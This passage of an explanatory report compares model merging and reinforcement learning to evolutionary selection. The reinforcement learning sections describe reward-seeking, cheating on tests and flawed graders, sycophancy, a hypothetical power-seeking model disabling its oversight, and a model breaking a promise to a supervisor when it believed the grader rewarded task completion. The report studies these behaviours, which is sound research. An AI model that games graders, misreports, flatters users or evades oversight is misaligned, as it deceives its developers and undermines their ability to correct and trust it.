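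When a model's own adapter was left out of the sum, the other six had almost no effect on its accuracy, raising it by only 0.06 points. Adapters from two training runs on the same model had a similarity of 0.42, where 1 means identical directions, while those from different models had a similarity of about 0.001.

Watanabe and colleagues also trained a single adapter on all seven models at once, and it reached 89.3%. An adapter can therefore work in many models if it is trained to, which would give it more opportunities to spread.

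### Merging as blending and as recombination

Plain averaging of two models is close to blending inheritance. If only one parent has a task vector τ, their average has ½τ, and averaging that model with another that lacks τ leaves ¼τ. The skill may not fade in exact proportion to the weights, but repeated averaging eventually removes it. Adding task vectors avoids this loss because each one can keep its full strength, but each addition moves the merged model further from its ancestor.

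A search program can set how much a merged model takes from each parent. In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024) combined a Japanese language model with two English maths models, all descended from the same original model. Their program generated many merging recipes, tested the resulting models on 1,069 maths problems in Japanese, and used the best recipes as the basis for new ones.

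On a separate set of 250 problems, the three parents scored 9.6%, 18.4% and 30.0%, and the best model with mixed weights scored 52.0%. Its recipe gave the parents shares that added up to nearly 2. In an average they would add up to 1, so the search had moved away from averaging. With the same parents and standard settings, TIES scored only 4.4%, so much of the improvement came from selecting the recipe.

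Akiba and colleagues also tried a second kind of merging, in which the program chooses which layers to stack and whether to repeat any, but leaves each layer's weights unchanged. The layers are therefore recombined whole, somewhat like genes, rather than blended. The best stack without the earlier merged model scored 36.4%, and a stack that included it scored 55.2%. The program also had to tune how much to scale the signal between layers, because a layer may receive unfamiliar input in its new position.

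*Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (Abrantes, Lange and Tang, 2025) describes a program that also lets the boundaries between inherited pieces change. The program cuts two models' lists of weights at a random point, then mixes them in one ratio before the cut and the reverse ratio after it. If the ratio is 0.9, the new model's weights are mixed 90% from the first parent before the cut and 90% from the second after it. The new model enters a collection of 20 if it performs better than the worst model there.

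Merging made the models in the collection more alike, and without a way to preserve variety, the search settled on a worse solution. Abrantes and colleagues therefore limited the credit available for each test example and divided it among the models that solved it. This gave an advantage to models that solved examples the others failed on, even if their total scores were lower. The program also paired models with complementary strengths.

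Model merging provides the recombination that Elmore could not find in gradient descent. It can put a layer or a stretch of weights into a model without the parts it developed alongside, so the number of copies of that part can change independently of the others. In Hull's terms, the merged model is the interactor, because the search program tests it as a whole, and an intact layer that passes into later models is a replicator. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes evolutionary algorithms as the dominant way to search for merging recipes, so this is an established engineering method.

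### Family trees of published models

Most copying between models happens without such a program. People download a published model, fine-tune it and publish the result. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, and used the links between parent models and their offspring to build family trees.

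Some models leave far more descendants than others. One IBM language model had 18 direct offspring, but only two had offspring of their own. The family of 147 models spanned five generations. Related models resembled each other more than random pairs did, but two models with the same parent were usually more alike than either was to the parent. Random mutation would produce the opposite pattern, so Laufer and colleagues conclude that the changes are fast and tend to go in the same direction.

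The "genes" in this study were the models' labels and documentation, such as their licences and supported languages. Some of the resemblance between siblings may come from shared software, since about 30% of the descendants had documentation marked as automatically generated. That resemblance would arise without copying from the parent, as with thumbs in Godfrey-Smith's example. The study therefore shows that whole models have lineages and reproduce unequally, but it can't show which circuits spread.

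Fine-tuning also passes on all of a model's circuits together. Merging can separate them, but Laufer and colleagues found that merges are much rarer than other kinds of descent.

### Copies, but not inside one network

An adapter does well on all three questions. Its file contains exactly the numbers that belong to it, a computer can copy them without error, and people can strengthen the adapter or add it to more models without doing the same for any other part. However, an adapter includes everything that changed in one training run, which may cover more than one function. Yadav and colleagues reset 80% of the changes in their task vectors without lowering performance, so much of what people copy may be useless.

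People or search programs do all the copying, but Godfrey-Smith's definition allows this, so adapters are replicators and meet even Dawkins's requirement. They also show that a learned part can be passed on separately when it is stored across many shared weights, contrary to what the standard objection infers from premise 3.

Merging can give a part an advantage that doesn't depend on its usefulness, as meiotic drive does for a gene. When TIES chooses a sign, larger changes count for more. If three models each change a weight by −0.1 and a fourth changes it by +0.5, the total is +0.2, and the merged model receives the full +0.5. A model could therefore influence the result more just because its training made larger changes. Hitit and colleagues suspect that this sensitivity to size explains why TIES got worse on one of their models as they merged more versions. Nobody has shown, however,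 that this bias in the merging rule has caused a harmful part to spread.

The objection remains strong for training, because the copies appear only afterwards. The competition is then between models that people or programs compare, not between circuits in one network. An adapter could spread at the expense of the models that carry it only if it led people to copy it more often despite the harm, for instance by raising scores on popular tests while causing problems those tests don't measure.

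## Reasoning patterns in reinforcement learning: units defined by behaviour, not by storage

Adapters spread only when a person or a search program copies them from one model to another. Reinforcement learning creates something closer to a population while training a single model. The model makes many attempts at each task, and training raises the probability of the kinds of attempt that earned a reward. A way of reasoning can therefore become more common among the attempts, wherever the model stores it.

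### A population of attempts

A language model picks each word partly at random, so it can answer the same question in many ways. A common training method called GRPO makes use of this variety:

1. The model makes a group of attempts at one question, for example eight.
2. A *grader*, which may be a simple program or another model, gives each attempt a reward.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and usually divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the attempt's *advantage*.
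4. The program adjusts the weights so that attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage become less likely.

If two of the eight attempts earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the average is 0.25. Before the division, each successful attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.25.

A pattern that never appears in an attempt cannot earn a reward. If a pattern appears in 1% of attempts, and attempts are sampled in groups of eight, only about one group in 13 will contain it. But training runs are now so large that even very rare patterns appear. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a run with more than 100 million attempts in four weeks, enough for a one-in-a-million pattern to appear about 100 times.

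The training program uses the attempts to adjust the weights and then samples new attempts from the adjusted model, so attempts produce their successors only indirectly. A pattern passes from text to weights and back to text, much as birdsong passes from sound to a young bird's brain and back to sound. The comparison isn't exact, because the model could already produce the pattern before any particular attempt, and the attempt only makes the pattern slightly more common afterwards.

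Zhang and Li would probably not count the new attempts as descendants, for the same reason they rejected the artificial bacteria made in proportion to the survivors. But a pattern's share of the attempts carries over, which is heredity in the broad sense. If 10% of attempts show the pattern now, close to 10% will show it after the next small step, because the weights have hardly changed.

### Cognitive patterns as the units

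A cognitive pattern such as "work out what the grader wants, then do that" could appear in attempts at thousands of unrelated tasks. Some AI safety researchers predict what AI systems will be motivated to do using the *behavioral selection model*, which treats patterns like this as what training selects. They ask which patterns lead to actions during training that give those patterns influence once the AI system is in use.

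Several kinds of pattern could do well by this standard. One is reasoning aimed at reward, or at influence itself. Another is reasoning aimed at gaining power for some long-term purpose, which involves seeking reward because a high-scoring model is more likely to be deployed. A third is a collection of habits that happen to be rewarded in training, such as flattering users and writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem.

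If each of these worked perfectly, all three would produce the same behaviour in training and differ only later. A power-seeking model might disable its oversight when it got the chance, while one with a collection of habits probably wouldn't pursue such an unfamiliar plan. The boundary between two cognitive patterns therefore depends on what the model would do in other circumstances as well as what it does in training.

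The behavioral selection model leaves out some possible sources of motivation, as its proponents acknowledge. An AI system might change its aims by reflecting on them, and this could matter more than selection in training. Culture could also change its aims, as it has changed much of what people want. If AI systems had better memories and exchanged messages, they could pass ideas to one another while in use, without any reward from training.

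Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that would do as well as possible in training. The paper says it is far from certain that any of them will arise, partly because developers may be able to make well-intentioned motives almost as successful.

### How quickly a rare pattern spreads

Attempts with above-average rewards become more common, as fitter types do under the replicator equation, but the speed can be very different. The following example, calculated for this report, shows the difference.

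Suppose a pattern appears in a share p of attempts, and attempts that use it earn 0.2 more reward on average than the rest. The replicator equation gives

dp/dt = 0.2p(1 − p)

Now suppose that a single adjustable number z, called a *logit*, sets the share through p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Plain policy gradient training moves z in proportion to its effect on the average reward, which is 0.2p(1 − p). A change in z also changes p by a factor of p(1 − p), so

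dp/dt = 0.2p²(1 − p)²

The table gives the time each equation takes to bring the pattern to 50% of attempts, with both learning rates set to 1.

| Starting share | Replicator equation | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | 66 |
| 1% | 23 | 541 |
| 0.1% | 35 | 5,064 |

A higher learning rate would speed up the policy gradient, but it can't make the two columns match. Multiplying the rate by 23.5 would bring 541 down to 23, but a pattern that started at 0.1% would still take about 215 time units, compared with 35 under the replicator equation. A rare pattern keeps its full advantage under the replicator equation, as a rare gene does, but the policy gradient changes it slowly because few attempts provide evidence in its favour and because a change in z has little effect on p when p is small.

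The difference comes from how the policy turns adjustable numbers into probabilities. The natural gradient corrects for this by dividing the slope by p(1 − p), which recovers the replicator equation. Some simpler forms of learning also follow that equation. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) cites earlier work that used it to describe agents learning independently by trial and error. A language model has billions of weights instead of one logit, so neither column is a forecast for a real training run.

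Reflection AI tried to forecast real runs with a similar equation. Let L be a behaviour's log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and let g be its reward advantage, measured in standard deviations within a group. Then

dL/dt ≈ 2κηg × p(1 − p)

where κη is a constant that the company estimated from a single run. Reflection AI calls this a "replicator-type" equation. However, under the replicator equation, a constant reward advantage makes the log-odds rise at a constant rate. Here the rate also depends on p(1 − p), so the equation has the same form as the policy gradient in the example.

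A related equation for reward, using the constant from that one run, predicted the gains in 318 training runs with a correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a simpler prediction based on the best the model could do in several tries. The equation for behaviours also correctly predicted whether particular bad habits would become more or less common under different reward rules. These predictions are useful to developers, but they don't show which equation is right, since both predict that a behaviour grows when g is positive and shrinks when g is negative.

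### Early leads

Because training strengthens common patterns faster, how common a pattern is at the start can matter more than how much reward it earns. In 2026 Geodesic, an AI safety research group, analysed a simple model with three actions: failing a task, completing it honestly, and cheating. The honest method works on 80% of tasks, for an average reward of 0.8, and cheating always works, for an average reward of 1.

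Suppose the model starts by failing 90% of the time, working honestly 9% of the time and cheating 1% of the time. The average reward is 0.082. Each action's logit rises in proportion to its share times its advantage:

honest: 0.09 × (0.8 − 0.082) ≈ 0.065

cheating: 0.01 × (1 − 0.082) ≈ 0.009

Under the policy gradient, honest work therefore increases its lead at first, even though cheating earns more reward. Under the replicator equation, cheating would gain on honest work from the start. If the policy gradient runs for long enough, cheating eventually overtakes honest work there too, because it still has an advantage once failures have become rare.

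If two actions have the same reward, the more common one keeps increasing its lead. Random sampling can also create a lead. When Geodesic simulated training on small batches with two equally rewarded actions that started at equal shares, either one could come to dominate, depending on which the model happened to try more often early on.

Geodesic extended the model from actions to motives. Two patterns of thought completed the task equally often in training, but only one did so reliably in new situations. Runs with different starting mixtures of the two looked identical throughout training but behaved differently afterwards. Geodesic presents these as illustrations of what might happen in language models and notes that the exact dynamics depend on how the policy assigns probabilities.

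### Traits that rise without being rewarded

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, applied the *Price equation*, a general accounting rule for evolutionary change, to reinforcement learning. Each possible attempt has a trait score s, such as 1 if it is sycophantic and 0 if it isn't. The weighting ω is the attempt's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The change in the average trait, T, is

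ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + average of (ω × Δs)

The first term, *selection*, is positive if attempts with the trait become more likely. The second, *transmission*, covers changes in the trait scores themselves. Suppose two of four equally likely attempts are sycophantic, and a training step makes those two 10% more likely and the other two 10% less likely. The selection term is 0.05, and the share of sycophantic attempts rises from 50% to 55%.

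The trait doesn't have to cause the reward. Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the model learned to follow almost every suggestion, including wrong ones. Suggestions had almost no effect on the model by the end of training if they were right 25% of the time or less.

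They call such a trait a hitchhiker, because the reward doesn't include it. But in this experiment, following the suggestions was probably useful in itself, at least for a model that was bad at arithmetic. It became harmful only in the tests, where all the suggestions were wrong.

The sum of the selection terms matched the measured change in sycophancy to within 0.033. This shows that the researchers could estimate selection from samples, but it isn't an independent test of a theory, because the Price equation is true by definition. Soubki and colleagues point out that the equation describes changes that have already happened and can't predict a whole training run without further assumptions.

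### A toy model of reward-seeking

*Physics of RL*, a 2026 essay, presents a mathematical model of when training will favour *reward-seeking*, the habit of reasoning about how to earn reward and acting on the result. An AI model can also earn high rewards without thinking about reward, by learning what works in each training environment. The essay calls this *local skill*.

In one environment, the average reward is

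R = ps + (1 − p)l

where p is the probability of reward-seeking, s is the average reward when the model does it, and l is the average reward when it doesn't. All three can change in training. If each has its own logit, following the gradient of R moves them at these rates:

- p's logit: p(1 − p)(s − l)
- s's logit: ps(1 − s)
- l's logit: (1 − p)l(1 − l)

Each rate is also multiplied by a constant called its *learnability*. The pattern spreads while s is greater than l. But each skill improves only through attempts that use it, so when p is small, the local skill gets nearly all the practice.

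As a rough example, suppose p starts at 1%, s at 0.7 and l at 0.5, and all three learnabilities are 1. Reward-seeking then starts with an advantage of 0.2, as in the earlier example. The local skill reaches 0.7 after about 3.6 time units, when p is still about 1%, and from then on reward-seeking is a disadvantage. Even with a constant advantage, reward-seeking would have needed 541 time units to reach 50%. For the advantage to last that long, the local skill would have to be learned about 150 times more slowly.

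Reward-seeking can still win in a single environment if it starts with an advantage and the local skill improves slowly, or if reward-seeking improves very quickly.

Training in many environments changes the result because learning can transfer between them. Suppose that strengthening reward-seeking in one environment strengthens it half as much in every other, while local skills don't transfer at all. With N environments, the logit for reward-seeking moves 1 + (N − 1)/2 times as fast, so about 300 environments would provide the missing factor of 150.

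*Physics of RL* finds the same general relationship. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs before it dominates, and the relationship is close to a straight line on a log-log plot. Simulations with environments that differed from one another gave similar slopes. The exact numbers of environments mean little, because the simulations used scales chosen to make the different versions comparable.

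The essay describes its assumptions as strong and unrealistic. It assumes that every attempt either is or isn't reward-seeking, and that transfers from different environments add up. It also assumes that getting better at a task through reward-seeking doesn't help the model do it without reward-seeking, or vice versa, although reasoning about a grader would presumably work better in a model that had also learned to program. Finally, it assumes that the model trains in all environments at once and that reasoning about reward uses no resources. One reader suggested accounting for those resources, which could either favour or disfavour reward-seeking. It might be a wasteful extra step on top of a local skill, or it might use fewer resources than the thousands of local skills it replaces.

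Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, broadens the question from reward-seeking to any trait that becomes more common during training. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the training pressures behind such changes, so researchers can compare arguments that have mostly been verbal. The team tested it on several training pipelines and models.

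### Measuring reward-seeking in a real training run

Researchers can sometimes see reward-seeking in a model's written reasoning. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asked an OpenAI model for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. They also cite an Anthropic report in which a monitor detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training attempts.

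But a model may act on its beliefs about a grader without writing them down, or write them down and ignore them. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed a model's beliefs and measured the effect on its behaviour. They made two copies of the model and trained each on invented articles, papers and textbooks. In the first copy's documents, the grader prefers a certain style of code and the developer prefers the opposite style. The second copy's documents reverse these preferences. The *grader gap* is how much more often the first copy uses that style than the second does.

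If the first copy uses the style 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points. A model with only a general tendency to use the style would use it equally often in both copies, so its gap would be zero. A model that does what the developer wants would have a negative gap.

The researchers applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. On three neutral questions about coding style, the grader gap tended to grow from early versions to late ones. The gaps stayed small when the documents set other authorities, such as the user and the developer, against each other. Training had therefore made the model more responsive to the grader's supposed wishes in particular, rather than to authority in general.

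Two further tests were about honesty. In one, the model promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found it couldn't finish the task without the tool. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task. The early version was much less affected by this belief.

Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on models whose tendencies they already knew. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on coding tasks had a gap of 86 points on one feature, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Three other models were each trained to please a different authority, and on a set of short programming tasks each showed the largest gap for the authority it was trained to please.

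These experiments distinguish reward-seeking from other behaviour by changing the model's beliefs about the grader, without locating it in the weights. They also show that reward-seeking can increase during training while deference to other authorities hardly changes. They don't show that it increased because reward-seeking attempts earned more reward. To show that, researchers would need to know how often those attempts occurred at each stage of training and how much reward they earned compared with other attempts.

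### Where shared storage still matters

Cognitive patterns offer a reply to the standard objection that a circuit has no structure of its own to pass on. A pattern needs only a share of attempts that persists and can change, and this share is a definite number even if the pattern uses the same weights as its rivals. In Geodesic's model, honest work and cheating compete for the same 100% of attempts, whether or not they have separate circuits.

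However, training changes that share by changing weights. If the weights that produce one pattern also produce another, rewarding the first strengthens the second. The overlap between circuits then shows up as transfer from one pattern to another, or as transfer of the same pattern from one environment to another.

Reflection AI trained a model on tasks in which it had to ask a simulated user for missing information. The model then began to ask unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations, a habit the company reduced by adding graders that penalised it. Training had strengthened two patterns together that a person would consider different: asking when information is missing and asking all the time.

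Evidence about how far patterns transfer is mixed:

- Good behaviour can spread widely. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that a small amount of training in traits such as honesty improved results on 44 of 53 tests. Training on health conversations alone also reduced cheating and deception elsewhere.
- Cheating spread only partly in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. Two models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also cheated in a chess test, but sometimes ignored obvious shortcuts.
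- Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a version of Claude that Anthropic deliberately trained on flawed tasks. It cheated on other graded tasks but was no worse than the ordinary model when nobody seemed to be grading it. Anthropic could get it to do things it would otherwise refuse by adding a visible grader.

In the last case, the pattern seems to occur when a grader is present, whatever the subject of the task. Defining the unit as "cheating at programming" would have been too narrow, and "being unethical" would have been too broad. Behaviour can show where a pattern's boundary lies only when it is tested in several settings.

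Studies of the weights suggest that different improvements may share a lot of storage. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) found that the rank-one part of the change in each weight matrix accounted for most of the improvement in reasoning. Patterns that depend on the same direction would be hard to strengthen separately, although other parts of the network could still determine when each appears.

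*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning made only small internal changes, mostly in features for formatting near the end of the network. Adjusting those features directly gave about 80% of the benefit of training. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning mainly brings out what the model could already do. Other researchers argue that long training adds new abilities. If the paper is right, selection among reasoning patterns resembles Arthur's progressive sieve, which sorts what is already there.

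### Can a pattern spread while lowering the reward?

The advantage of a driving gene such as the mouse t haplotype appears in the transmission term of the Price equation. A carrier male has one t copy of the chromosome and one normal copy, but he passes t to far more than half of his offspring. This gain can outweigh the loss in the selection term when carriers have fewer offspring.

If anyone can identify a trait by reading an attempt, the transmission term for that trait is zero. A sycophantic answer remains sycophantic however much the model changes, so the trait can become more common only if training makes such answers more likely. It can't spread through biased transmission, as driving genes do.

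But the selection term depends on changes in probability, which don't always follow the reward in the same environment. Suppose a pattern is equally common in two environments and raises the reward by 0.2 in the first but lowers it by 0.1 in the second. Suppose too that a push on its logit in either environment moves the logit in the other by a fraction c of that amount. In the second environment, the logit then changes in proportion to

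0.2c − 0.1

If c is more than one half, the pattern spreads there even though it does harm. The total reward across both environments still rises, so this is closer to a useful gene with a harmful side effect than to meiotic drive. In general, a small step along the exact gradient can't lower the total reward that training measures. Real training estimates the gradient from samples, so a pattern that lowers total reward could spread for a while by chance, but sampling error would help its rivals just as often.

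A pattern that systematically lowered the reward and still spread would need some way to influence its own updates. For example, a model that understood its training might avoid trying alternatives that would earn more reward, so training would never reinforce them. None of the experiments above found this.

A pattern can much more easily gain at the expense of what the developers wanted the reward to measure. For example, cheating on a badly designed test raises the reward but makes the model less useful. Reward-seeking can also survive attempts to remove it. Højmark and colleagues warn that penalising bad behaviour may change only what the model believes the grader rewards, not its habit of following the grader.

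This is close to Christiano's worry about patterns that gain influence, except that a reasoning pattern can grow from a small part of what the model does, appearing in 1% of attempts, to nearly the whole policy, appearing in 99%. Selection among parts of the model then becomes selection of the model's overall behaviour.
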